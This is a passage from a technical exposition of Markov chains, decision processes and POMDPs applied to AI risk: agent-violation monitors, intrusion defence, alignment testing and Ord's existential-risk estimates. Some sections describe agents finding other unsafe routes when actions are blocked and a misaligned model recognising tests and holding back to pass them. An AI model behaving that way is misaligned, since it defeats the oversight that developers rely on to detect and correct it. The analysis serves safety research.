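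$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\\0.2&0.3\end{pmatrix},\quad (I-Q)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The violation probability is 0.4 from the exposed state and 0.2 from the safe state. A run that starts in the safe state spends, on average, five steps there and one step in the exposed state, and each exposed step has a 0.2 chance of violation.

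Dhodapkar and Pishori apply the same formula and get a violation probability of 1 from every state, because their chain has no "finished" state in which a run can end without a violation. They attribute the result to the monotone state and conclude that every agent left unsupervised forever will commit a violation. But the example above is also monotone, and its probabilities are below 1. Deleting "finished" from the example and rescaling the other probabilities would raise both figures to 1. In their data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. They acknowledge that agents complete their tasks and stop, and they base their predictions on the chance of a violation within a few steps.

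*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method for fitting chains to agent records, with both success and failure as endings. The probabilities of reaching each ending within $h$ steps are then $(I-Q^h)B$. In the example, an agent that starts safe commits a violation within five steps with probability 0.095, a little under half the eventual probability of 0.2.

The method also adds one to every count before dividing, a standard precaution called Laplace smoothing, so that a move nobody has seen does not get probability zero. This greatly affects the estimates for rare disasters. If a chain has six transient states and one of them occurs 20 times without a failure, smoothing gives it a failure probability of 1 in 28, or 3.6%, almost all of which comes from the added counts.

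### What the agent records show

The risk depended mostly on the kind of task. In research and communication tasks, such as writing to clients, an agent at the Mild level had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps, and an agent at the Elevated level had a 96.9% chance. In data-handling tasks, the chance was 56% to 67%, whatever the agent's starting level. In system administration and debugging, it stayed below 5%. Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a point of no return if the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. This is a much weaker condition than in an LTS, where a point of no return must have no remaining path to safety.

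All 100 communication runs ended in a violation. This may be partly because runs are labelled by the tools an agent uses, not by the content of its messages. An email sent after the agent has read a sensitive file counts as a violation even if the agent removed all sensitive content from the email. Dhodapkar and Pishori concede that this may inflate the rate.

In the chain fitted to all the tasks together, Mild seemed more dangerous than Critical, with a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps against 29.5%. This was because the Mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, where violations were universal, while the Critical states were spread across all four kinds of task. Within each kind, higher levels were more dangerous, as expected. The state should therefore include the kind of task. Fitting a separate chain for each kind has the same effect.

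Dhodapkar and Pishori used these chains to build a monitor that looks up the current violation probability at every step and intervenes when it passes a threshold. On 72 held-out runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (95%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (12%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of violations and raised false alarms in 38% of the safe runs.

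The comparison makes the Markov chain look better than it should, though. A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task, without looking at what the agent does, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full data (97%) and raised false alarms in 20 of the other 171 runs (12%). The monitor's figures are nearly the same, and the paper does not test such a rule. The monitor has the advantage of letting an agent work until it reaches a risky state, but its accuracy is weak evidence that the step-by-step probabilities add much.

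The Markov property holds only roughly. A model that uses the present risk level predicts the next level correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raises this to 81.6%, and a statistical test rejects the simpler model. Merging 60 states into five probably explains part of this. The mild level includes both an agent that has read a sensitive file but not yet used the network and an agent that has used the network but seen only internal data. The first is one email away from a violation, while the second would usually need two more steps. The previous level helps to distinguish them. However, a version of the monitor that also used the previous level gave identical results on the test runs.

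Some tests of the Markov assumption can miss a violation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 15 sets of records from a process in which the next state depends on the last two states. A test that compared only how long successful runs took accepted the ordinary Markov chain every time, while a direct comparison with a model that uses the last two states rejected it every time.

Getting enough data is also a problem. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, built a similar monitor for simulated household robots and self-driving cars from 30 runs per scenario. They calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household robots. That guarantee would cover only sampling error, and would not help if the states leave out something that matters, which Wang and colleagues name as a main threat to their results.

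### Why interventions need a richer model

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the type of response to a monitor's warnings made a large difference to both safety and task completion. Without monitoring, the household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Halting it whenever the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6% but also cut task completion to 10.4%. Adding a warning to its instructions at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%.

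The agent may also react to an intervention. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. A chain estimated from runs without interventions can't predict this. Each intervention changes what the agent does next, so the model needs a separate set of transition probabilities for each one.

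A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability $P_a(s,t)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $t$ under action $a$, and usually a cost for each action in each state. At each step, someone picks an action and incurs its cost, and the next state is drawn from the probabilities for that action. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen note in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* that a Markov chain is an MDP with only one option in each state, and that fixing a policy (a rule for choosing actions) turns any MDP into a Markov chain. A policy may depend on the whole history or choose actions at random, but for many questions the best policy assigns a fixed action to each state.

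### Defending a computer system

*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) analyses roughly the smallest MDP that can represent a response to cyberattacks. Kreidl wrote the paper in 2010, but a journal rejected it because its reviewers found the model too simple for practical use. Kreidl posted it online in 2025, essentially unreviewed. The paper contains no data from real attacks. The model is useful here because readers can solve it by hand and see where each result comes from.

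The system is in one of three states: Normal, Attacked or Failed. At every stage the defender can wait, defend or reset. If the defender waits, a Normal system comes under attack with probability $p_A$, and an Attacked system fails with probability $p_F$. Defending repels an attack with probability $p_D$. A reset always restores an Attacked system and restores a Failed one with probability $p_R$. Each stage of continuing attack costs $c_A$, each stage of continuing failure costs $c_F$, each defence costs $c_D$ and each reset costs $c_R$. Kreidl assumes that a reset costs more than a defence and no more than a stage of failure.

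The defender can take three actions in each of three states, which makes 27 possible policies. An optimal policy has the lowest long-run average cost per stage, and Kreidl shows that only three of the 27 can be optimal. In all three, the defender waits in Normal and resets in Failed. They differ in what the defender does during an attack.

We can compare the three using invented numbers. Each stage is one day. On a normal day, an attack begins with probability 0.1. An ongoing attack causes a failure with probability 0.2 per day, and a defence stops it with probability 0.5. A reset always works. The penalty is 3 for each day under attack, 10 for each defence and 20 for each reset. A cycle runs from one reset to the next.

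| During an attack | Days per cycle | Cost per cycle | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 16 | 35 | 2.19 |
| Defend | 71 | 135 | 1.90 |
| Reset | 11 | 20 | 1.82 |

Under the waiting policy, for instance, a cycle has ten normal days, five days of attack at a cost of 3 each, and one day for the reset. Defending makes failures much rarer than waiting does, but resetting at once has an even lower average daily cost. If a defence cost 4 instead of 10, defending would clearly have the lowest average cost, at 1.06 a day.

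Kreidl's main result is that defending can be the wrong choice even when the defender always knows the state of the system and the defence nearly always works. Repelling an attack has to be paid for again at the next attack, and when resets are reliable a failure costs no more than one reset. Under the same assumption, the choice between waiting and resetting early does not depend on how fast attacks succeed. Waiting is cheaper exactly when

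$$\frac{c_A}{c_R}<\frac{p_A}{1+p_A},$$

that is, when attacks are frequent enough. A system under constant attack gets little from an early reset, because the next attack starts soon afterwards.

If a reset after a failure works with a probability below $p_F/(p_F+p_A)$, which is 2/3 with the numbers above, resetting early is better than waiting, whatever the costs. If a failure has a far higher cost than anything else and a reset might not undo it, resetting at the first sign of attack is the only sensible policy of the three.

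That last case is closest to an AI catastrophe, but the average cost per day is a poor measure of irreversible harm. As $p_R$ approaches zero, the average costs of waiting and defending approach the same value, $c_F+c_R$, even though defending postpones the failure. This happens because the system spends nearly all of its time in Failed, so the good years before the failure barely affect the average. For an irreversible catastrophe, it makes more sense to minimise the probability that it ever happens, or that it happens within a given period.

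### Finding the best policy

Comparing every policy is practical when there are only 27. With twenty states and three actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion policies, so a different method is necessary.

To continue the agent example, suppose an operator can cut an exposed agent's network access. The violation probability per step then falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Without the network the agent also finishes less often, with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, and it stays exposed with probability 0.85. Write $x_s$ for the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 in "violation" and 0 in "finished". In the other states it satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

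$$x_s=\min_a\sum_t P_a(s,t)\,x_t.$$

The best result from here is the result of the best action now, followed by the best decisions afterwards. For the exposed state this becomes

$$x_E=\min\{0.2+0.5\,x_E,\ \ 0.05+0.85\,x_E\},$$

and the solution is $x_E=1/3$, with the network cut. From safe the probability is half that, 1/6. Cutting the network reduces the risk per step by three quarters, but it reduces the total risk only from 40% to 33%, because the agent stays exposed more than three times as long.

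*Value iteration* solves the equation by starting with 0 everywhere except in "violation", substituting these values into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeating. For the exposed state, the values are 0.05, then 0.0925, then about 0.129, rising towards 1/3. After $h$ rounds, the value is the lowest probability of a violation within $h$ steps. A short horizon can mislead. Over five steps, the horizon in *SafetyDrift*, cutting the network seems to halve the risk, from 39% to 19%.

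It is often hard to know when to stop. If the program stops as soon as a round changes the value by less than 0.001, the answer here is still about 0.005 too low. Baier and colleagues point to a modified version that stops only when the values are close to the solution.

A *linear program*, a problem of maximising a sum subject to linear inequalities, avoids the repetition. It replaces the minimum by one inequality for each action, $x_s\le\sum_t P_a(s,t)\,x_t$, and looks for the largest values that satisfy them all. In the example the inequalities for the two actions simplify to $x_E\le 0.4$ and $x_E\le 1/3$, and the one for the safe state to $x_S\le x_E/2$. The largest values allowed are 1/3 and 1/6, as before. (In general, a graph search first has to find the states from which some policy avoids the violation for certain, and set their values to 0.)

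### Maximum and minimum

Replacing "min" by "max" in the Bellman equation gives the highest violation probability over all policies. In the example it is 0.4 from exposed and 0.2 from safe. Every policy's violation probability lies between the minimum and the maximum, even if the policy chooses at random or bases its choices on the full history.

Which end of the range to report depends on who chooses. An operator with full control over the network switch can achieve the minimum. If an attacker chooses, the maximum is the right figure, because a lower one would be correct only if the attacker made a mistake. The maximum is also the right figure when nothing is known about how the choice is made. If a regulator requires a violation probability of at most 25% from the start, the maximum of 20% proves that the agent meets the requirement however anyone uses the switch.

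The maximum gives this certainty by assuming, pessimistically, that the chooser sees the current state, knows all the probabilities and wants the worst outcome. Most criminals don't meet all three conditions. An analyst with evidence about a chooser's habits should add it to the model as probabilities.

Kreidl's model treats attacks as random events, and the ranking of the policies depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that an attacker controls the timing and strikes on every normal day. With the same costs as before, waiting now costs 5.00 a day, defending 7.94 and resetting 10.00, which reverses the order of the three policies. Resetting early was best against random attacks but is worst here, because the attacker forces a reset every second day. For a fixed defence policy, the worst case is found by maximising the cost over the attacker's choices. If the defender and the attacker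 can each adapt to the other, the problem becomes a game, and Kreidl describes extending the model that far as a formidable research challenge.

### The time it takes

MDPs are tractable in theory because they can be written as linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, here the number of states, actions and digits in the probabilities. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, first presented in 1995, show that the linear program has one variable per state and one inequality for each pair of state and action. Their program minimises discounted costs, in which later costs count for less, and they note that minimising the expected cost of reaching a target is an equivalent problem under reasonable assumptions. The program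 for reachability probabilities has the same form. A graph search can determine whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1, without using the exact probabilities.

The algorithms with the polynomial guarantee are slow, so in practice people mostly use others, usually policy iteration. Policy iteration evaluates a policy, improves the action in every state where it can, and repeats. Littman and colleagues left open whether this could take exponentially many rounds. Fearnley showed in 2010 that it can for total and average rewards, though only on specially constructed examples (cited in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, 2022).

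The polynomial bound applies to the explicit model, with every state written out, so it is no protection against state space explosion.

### When nobody can see the state

An MDP assumes that the decision-maker knows the current state. A defender often can't tell whether an intruder is already inside, and a developer can't directly observe whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A *partially observable* MDP (POMDP) represents this uncertainty by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The policy can use the observations but not the state.

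What the decision-maker has instead is a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new belief in state $s$ is

$$b'(s)\ \propto\ O(z\mid s)\sum_r P_a(r,s)\,b(r),$$

where $O(z\mid s)$ is the probability of seeing $z$ in state $s$, and the symbol $\propto$ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a developer thinks that a model is misaligned with probability 10%, and has a test that flags 60% of misaligned models and 10% of aligned ones. After a flag the probability rises to 40%. After a pass it falls to 4.7%. The belief contains everything in the past observations and actions that is relevant to future decisions, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs.

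That MDP can have infinitely many states, because each test result may produce a new belief. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP with an unlimited horizon, whether some policy succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The problem is also undecidable for discounted, total and average rewards, and for the goal of avoiding certain states, which is the natural goal when those states represent a catastrophe.

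The proof relies on a result about probabilistic automata, machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between states. No algorithm can decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with probability above the threshold. A decision-maker who learns nothing from observations must choose the whole sequence of actions in advance, which is equivalent to choosing a string, so an algorithm for POMDPs would also solve the automata problem.

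In general, even an approximate answer cannot be computed. According to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026), it is undecidable whether the best probability of reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3. It is decidable whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1, but *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) lists this problem as EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

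These results concern POMDPs as a class, and many individual ones can be solved. With a limited number of steps, only finitely many beliefs can arise, and a program can in principle examine them all. Algorithms can also approximate discounted costs, because discounting makes costs in the distant future very small. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) instead limits the policy's memory to a fixed, finite size, which makes the problem decidable and NP-complete. A proposed policy can then be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

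A developer who already has a few rules in mind only needs to check each one. Suppose the test above runs every month, and a misaligned model that stays in use after the test causes a disaster with probability 5% that month. One rule withdraws the model at the first flag. Another withdraws it after two flags in a row, so the state must include the previous result. With that addition, each combination of rule and model type is an ordinary Markov chain, and the absorption formula gives the answer. If the model is misaligned, the probability of a disaster before withdrawal is 3.2% under the first rule and 15.2% under the second. If it is aligned, the first rule withdraws it after 10 months on average and the second after 110.

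Those figures assume that each month's test is an independent draw. Kreidl points out that an attacker in a computer network may hold back when monitoring is most intense. A misaligned model that recognised the test could do the same. Passing ten tests in a row would then be little better evidence of alignment than passing one.

The prospects are better in a *revealing* POMDP, where every state the system visits has some chance of being identified with certainty. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) lists reachability questions for this class as decidable, including those about exact thresholds. An audit that occasionally settled whether a model is misaligned would put the developer's problem in this class, even if most audits were inconclusive. The test in the example would not, because its results only shift the odds.

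## A century of existential risks as a continuous-time Markov chain

The developer's problem had a natural time step, the monthly test, but many risks have none. A war or a pandemic can start on any day, and one scenario may mix events that take days with others that take decades. A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) handles such cases by giving each move a rate instead of a probability per step.

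In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of eleven causes will produce an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His highest estimate is one in ten, for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, so the term covers an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. Ord's figures are probabilities for the whole century, and a CTMC can spread them over time and treat the causes as competing risks.

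### The rate matrix

A CTMC has a finite set of states and a rate matrix $Q$. For different states $k$ and $l$, the entry $q_{kl}$ is the rate of moving from $k$ to $l$, so the probability of that move over a short time $h$ is about $q_{kl}h$. Each diagonal entry $q_{kk}$ is minus the sum of the other entries in its row, so each row sums to zero. Blevins (2024), who models competing firms this way in *Leveraging Uniformization and Sparsity for Computation of Continuous Time Dynamic Discrete Choice*, explains that the wait in state $k$ is therefore exponential with rate $-q_{kk}$, and the next state is $l$ with probability $-q_{kl}/q_{kk}$. Teaching slides for the model checker PRISM describe this as a race between the possible moves, like the one between the report and the criminal in the jailbreak story, and add that the rates of these moves sum to the rate of leaving the state.

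Take three states, Calm, Crisis (say, a war between great powers) and Catastrophe, with invented rates per year:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}-0.021&0.02&0.001\\0.2&-0.21&0.01\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A crisis starts about every 50 years and lasts about five years. During a crisis, the risk of catastrophe is ten times higher. The row of zeros makes Catastrophe an absorbing state, meaning the chain never leaves it.

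If the row vector $p(t)$ holds the probability of being in each state at time $t$, it obeys the *forward equations*

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(t)\,Q,\qquad\text{with solution}\qquad p(t)=p(0)\,e^{Qt}.$$

The matrix exponential $e^{Qt}$ is the sum $I+Qt+(Qt)^2/2!+(Qt)^3/3!+\dots$. Starting from Calm, the probability of a catastrophe within 100 years is 16.1%. Without crises it would be 9.5%.

### Uniformisation

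Adding up that series directly is a bad idea. The diagonal of $Q$ is negative, so the terms alternate in sign. In this small example, some terms reach hundreds of millions, and although they cancel to leave a probability below one, their rounding errors don't fully cancel. General-purpose methods avoid this problem, but *Computing performability measures in Markov chains by means of matrix functions* (2018) notes that computing the whole exponential takes time cubic in the number of states, which rules it out for large models.

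The usual alternative is *uniformisation*, which Jensen introduced in 1953. It goes like this:

1. Choose a rate $\eta$ above the fastest rate of leaving any state. The fastest here is 0.21, so 0.25 will do.
2. Imagine a clock that ticks at random moments, on average $\eta$ times a year.
3. Build the matrix $\Sigma=I+Q/\eta$, which gives the probabilities of moving at each tick. From Calm, the chain stays put with probability 0.916, enters Crisis with probability 0.08 and ends in Catastrophe with probability 0.004.
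4. Average over the number of ticks, which follows a Poisson distribution:

$$p(t)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}e^{-\eta t}\frac{(\eta t)^j}{j!}\;p(0)\,\Sigma^j.$$

The chain stays where it is at most ticks when it is in a state with slow exits, so all the original rates are preserved. *Factored Filtering of Continuous-Time Systems* (2012) points out that this differs from cutting time into equal slices, because the ticks come at irregular intervals. No term in the sum is negative, so there is no cancellation. The error from stopping the sum early can be bounded in advance, since it is at most the probability of more ticks than have been counted. In the example, a century has 25 ticks on average, and stopping after 52 leaves an error below one in a million.

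Each extra tick requires one multiplication of a vector by $\Sigma$, which uses only the nonzero entries. In Blevins's example, a 100-state model of engine replacement, only 298 of the matrix's 10,000 entries are nonzero. The number of ticks becomes a problem when a model mixes fast and slow moves. If the model of the century also contained the jailbreak story, its one-day reports would require about 41,000 ticks per century.

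### Rates that change

So far the rates have been constant, which makes the chain *time-homogeneous*. Few people think the risk from AI will be the same in 2030 as in 2100. If the rates vary over time, the chain is *inhomogeneous*, and the forward equations become $dp/dt=p(t)\,Q(t)$.

Adding up the rates over time and taking the exponential of the total gives the right answer in general only if the matrices for different times commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. Ignoring this condition has visible consequences for Ord's figures, as we will see. A safer approach is to treat the rates as constant over short intervals and solve one interval after another. According to *Convergence Analysis of Discrete Diffusion Model* (2024), such step functions can approximate any varying rate matrix as closely as one likes.

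More precise results take longer to compute, though. *On-the-fly Uniformization of Time-Inhomogeneous Infinite Markov Population Models* (Andreychenko, Crouzen and colleagues, 2010) extends uniformisation to rates that vary over time. The probabilities at a tick then depend on when the tick occurs, so the method replaces each one with its lowest value during the interval, which loses some probability. On a model of gene activity in a growing cell, using short intervals with room for five ticks lost 0.05% of the probability and took 14 minutes. Using longer intervals with room for twenty ticks lost 9.9% and took three minutes.

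### Ord's estimates as rates

The simplest model of Ord's century avoids these difficulties. It has one state in which humanity carries on and one absorbing state for each cause of existential catastrophe, so ordinary integrals are enough to analyse it.

We assume that Ord's figure $q$ for each cause is the probability that it would strike within the century if it were the only danger. If the rate $\mu$ is constant, then $1-e^{-100\mu}=q$, so Ord's one-in-30 chance for engineered pandemics gives a rate of 0.034% a year. If the rate varies, its integral over the century must equal $-\ln(1-q)$. Ord's table doesn't show how the rates change over time, so the modeller has to choose, and the shapes below are only for demonstration.

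| Cause | Ord's estimate | Assumed rate | Probability that it strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | doubles every ten years | 9.3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | constant | 3.2% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | constant | 3.2% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | constant | 1.9% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | peaks in year 30 at twice its base level | 0.095% |
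| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | constant | 0.094% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | doubles every ten years | 0.088% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | constant | 0.009% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | constant | 0.009% |

Asteroids and exploding stars, at one in a million and one in a billion, are too small to matter here.

The total probability of a catastrophe within 100 years is 17.8%. Ord's own total is one in six, or 16.7%, which he repeats in a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*. The gap is unimportant because Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Dividing or multiplying the AI estimate alone by three moves the total to 12% or 36%.

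An estimate is harder to repair when its category is vague. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes deliberate misuse of AI, or AI systems that destabilise nuclear deterrence. In a model with one absorbing state per cause, each catastrophe must belong to exactly one state. A pandemic engineered with an AI system's help could fall under two rows of the table, and the model would then count it twice.

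### Competing risks

Ord's estimates add up to 19.0%, more than the total of 17.8%, because only one cause can be the first to end the story. Actuaries call this *competing risks*. They distinguish the independent probability $q_i$, the chance that cause $i$ would strike if it were alone, from the dependent probability $p_i$, the chance that it strikes before any of the others:

$$p_i=\int_0^{100}\mu_i(t)\;e^{-\int_0^t\sum_j\mu_j(s)\,ds}\;dt.$$

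The exponential is the probability that nothing has happened by time $t$. The dependent probabilities add up to the total exactly.

Nuclear war and climate change have the same independent probability, 0.001, but the dependent probability is 0.00095 for nuclear war and 0.00088 for climate change. Nuclear war's is higher because its rate peaks early, while the climate rate is highest at the end of the century, when another catastrophe may already have happened. Taking the exponential of the summed rates is a shortcut that ignores this timing, so it gives 0.00091 for both. The total is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the error.

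Removing nuclear war lowers the total risk by about 0.00082, less than the 0.00095 it contributed, because a world that escapes a nuclear catastrophe in year 40 may still succumb to another risk in the remaining sixty years. The reduction is always the removed risk's independent probability times the chance of surviving everything else, here $0.001\times0.822$. Removing climate change, which has the same independent probability, would therefore lower the total by the same amount. Someone who cares only about reaching year 100 would be indifferent between the two, but someone who counts the years lived on the way should prefer to remove the earlier risk. Removing the AI risk would cut the total from 17.8% to 8.7%.

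The calculations so far assume that each cause has its own rate regardless of what else is happening, which Ord does not believe. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he estimated that wars between great powers contribute more than a percentage point of risk over the century, well above all the natural risks combined. Such a war has no row in the table because it acts through the risks already listed there. Including it requires a Crisis state like the one above, with its own rates towards each catastrophe, but then single integrals no longer suffice and we need the numerical methods again.

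### The expected time until a catastrophe

The same model gives an expected time until a catastrophe of about 194 years. This number is mostly an assumption, because more than half of it comes from the years after the first hundred, which Ord's table does not cover. A rate that doubles every ten years cannot do so forever, so for those later years the calculation keeps the AI rate at its year-100 level and sets the climate rate to zero.

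Different choices give wildly different answers, all with the same 17.8% in the first century:

| Assumption about the rates | Expected time |
|---|---|
| AI rate doubles every five years, then stays at its year-100 level | 148 years |
| AI rate doubles every ten years, then stays at its year-100 level | 194 years |
| All rates constant from the start | 509 years |
| AI rate doubles every ten years, then drops to zero | 1,007 years |

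(The starting rate has to change with the doubling time. With ten-year doubling, the AI rate starts at about 7 in a million per year, and with five-year doubling at about 1.4 in 100 million. Combining the first starting rate with the second doubling time would make an AI catastrophe within the century practically certain.)

The frozen rate is also hard to believe. It implies a 52% risk from AI in every later century, compared with 10% in the first. Ord expects the dangerous period to last a handful of centuries at most, because humanity will either reduce the risk or not survive it. The ten-year doubling is no better, since it puts half the century's AI risk into its last ten years. Anyone who expects AI to surpass humans in the next decade or two would put the peak much earlier. An earlier peak would leave the total risk at 17.8% but make the other causes less likely to strike first.

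### Are existential risks memoryless?

One can defend the Markov property here because it is hard to think of an existential risk that depends on which states came before. An asteroid, for example, is no more likely to hit because none has hit for a long time. If a risk grows as technology advances, the model can use a transition rate that varies with the date but not with earlier states.

For natural risks this seems right, and there is evidence about the rate. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Ord argues that natural risk must be below about one in 1,000 per century because humanity has survived for some 2,000 centuries. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion.

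The defence is weak for human-made risks. The simple model has only one state before the catastrophe, so no near miss, treaty or accident can change anything in it. The yearly risk of catastrophe may well rise the longer the world stays at three degrees of warming, and how one crisis ends may affect the next. A modeller can add states for the history that matters, or replace the exponential waiting times with another distribution, but either change needs numbers that Ord's table doesn't contain.

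Ord has had to give up a constant rate in another setting. He had proposed that an AI agent working on a long task has a constant chance per minute of going wrong. Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard rate is proportional to $t^{k-1}$ and is constant only if $k=1$. For every AI model tested, $k$ was below 1, typically about 0.6, so the hazard falls as the task goes on. Ord accepted this result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The constant rate had fitted the data reasonably well, and the choice of $k$ makes little difference near the middle of the range. But for a task ten times as long as one that an agent completes half the time, the predicted success rate is 0.1% with a constant hazard rate and 6% with $k=0.6$.

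Although failed tasks are not catastrophes, extrapolating a constant rate can mislead in both cases. A rate that fits well over one period can be badly wrong over ten. A falling hazard also doesn't prove that any single task gets safer as it goes on. If each task has its own constant failure rate, higher for hard tasks than for easy ones, the hard tasks tend to fail early and those still running are mostly easy. The average hazard then falls even though no individual rate has changed.

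### Not knowing the rate

That mixture is the main objection to turning Ord's probabilities into known rates. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the 10% estimate for AI combines a chance of about 50% that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that we then fail to stay in charge of our future. Much of the 10% is uncertainty about what kind of situation we are in, which behaves differently from a rate when the calculation covers a longer period.

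Two people can both put the risk of a catastrophe this century at 10% and still disagree about the longer term. If the risk is known to be 10% per century forever, the probability of a catastrophe within ten centuries is 65%, the same as for ten rounds of patching in the jailbreak story. If instead there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe is certain this century, and otherwise it is impossible, the probability is still 10% over ten centuries or a thousand. In that second case, survival until 2120 would show that a catastrophe is impossible.

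Ord's explanation suggests something in between. Suppose smarter-than-human AI has a 50% chance of arriving in each century until it does, that its arrival goes wrong one time in five, and that the danger is past if it goes well. (Only the first century's figures are Ord's.) This is a small CTMC with the states Before, Safe and Lost. The probability of being in Lost is 10% after one century and just under 20% after ten, and it never exceeds 20%. The uncertainty here is about whether an event will happen, so it can be represented by adding a state.

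If the rate itself is unknown, the modeller can run one copy of the chain for each plausible rate and weight the results. With equal credence in risks of 1% and 19% per century, the risk in the first century is again 10%, but the risk over ten centuries is 49% instead of 65%. Assuming a known, constant risk of 10% per century therefore overstates how fast risk accumulates. Surviving ten centuries would be evidence for the lower rate, raising its credence to 88% and reducing the risk in the eleventh century to about 3%. *The discount rate is not zero* cites a similar result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman, that the lowest plausible discount rate determines the average rate over long periods.

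The objection matters much less for the 17.8%. Ord's estimates already average over the uncertainty, and multiplying the survival probabilities remains correct as long as the causes are independent. The objection matters more for the expected time, which depends on what happens after the first century. People who survive that century will have learned something from it, and the model doesn't account for this.

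### When a yearly chain would do

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses Markov chains to model failures in workflows that include AI, and bases the choice between discrete and continuous time on whether steps or durations better approximate the events. Yearly steps are fine for Ord's century. The combined rate stays below 0.9% a year, so two causes would almost never strike in the same year and leave their order in doubt. A yearly chain can also handle varying rates easily, by using different probabilities each year. Even in the example with crises, treating the yearly rates as yearly probabilities changes the result only from 16.09% to 16.10%.

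We can calculate the 17.8% without a Markov chain, as one minus the product of the survival probabilities. The reduction from removing nuclear war follows from the same product. A Markov chain becomes necessary for questions about which cause comes first, or about states such as Crisis that raise several risks at once.

Continuous time is useful when several events can happen within one step of a discrete-time model. In the jailbreak example, a report takes a day on average and a criminal takes nine, so the cycle of discovery, report and patch can repeat several times in a year. A yearly chain would have to combine all the possible sequences into one table of probabilities. Blevins notes that such a table fills up with nonzero entries, while the rate matrix stays sparse because it lists only the direct moves. The rates are also easier to argue about, since each concerns a single kind of event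 and doesn't depend on a choice between monthly and yearly steps. However, they are fixed in advance, so representing a developer or government whose policy changes them requires a model with decisions.

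## How fast to develop AI: choosing rates over time

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that leaders of rival companies soon voiced support, and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Several economists and philosophers wrote models that year in which a lab or a state chooses how fast to develop AI while a catastrophe can occur at some rate.

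The basic formalism for such choices is the *continuous-time Markov decision process* (CTMDP). It has finite sets of states and actions, and under action $a$ the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ at rate $q_a(s,s')$. Until the action changes, the system behaves like a CTMC with these rates, so a CTMDP with only one action in each state is a CTMC. Song, Zhang and Godskesen (2012), in *Bisimulations and Logical Characterizations on Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes*, point out that CTMDPs also cover labelled transition systems and MDPs.

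### Speed and two kinds of hazard

The most obvious rate to control is the speed of development. Suppose that a lab runs an AI system which, simply by being in use, causes a catastrophe at a rate of 1% a month. Replacing it with a stronger system is also dangerous, and one upgrade in twenty ends in catastrophe. The first danger is a *state hazard*, which builds up with the time spent at a level of capability. The second is a *step hazard*, which comes with each advance, however long the lab waited before making it. If the lab upgrades at rate $v$ per month, the probability that this stage ends in catastrophe is

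$$\frac{0.01+0.05\,v}{0.01+v}.$$

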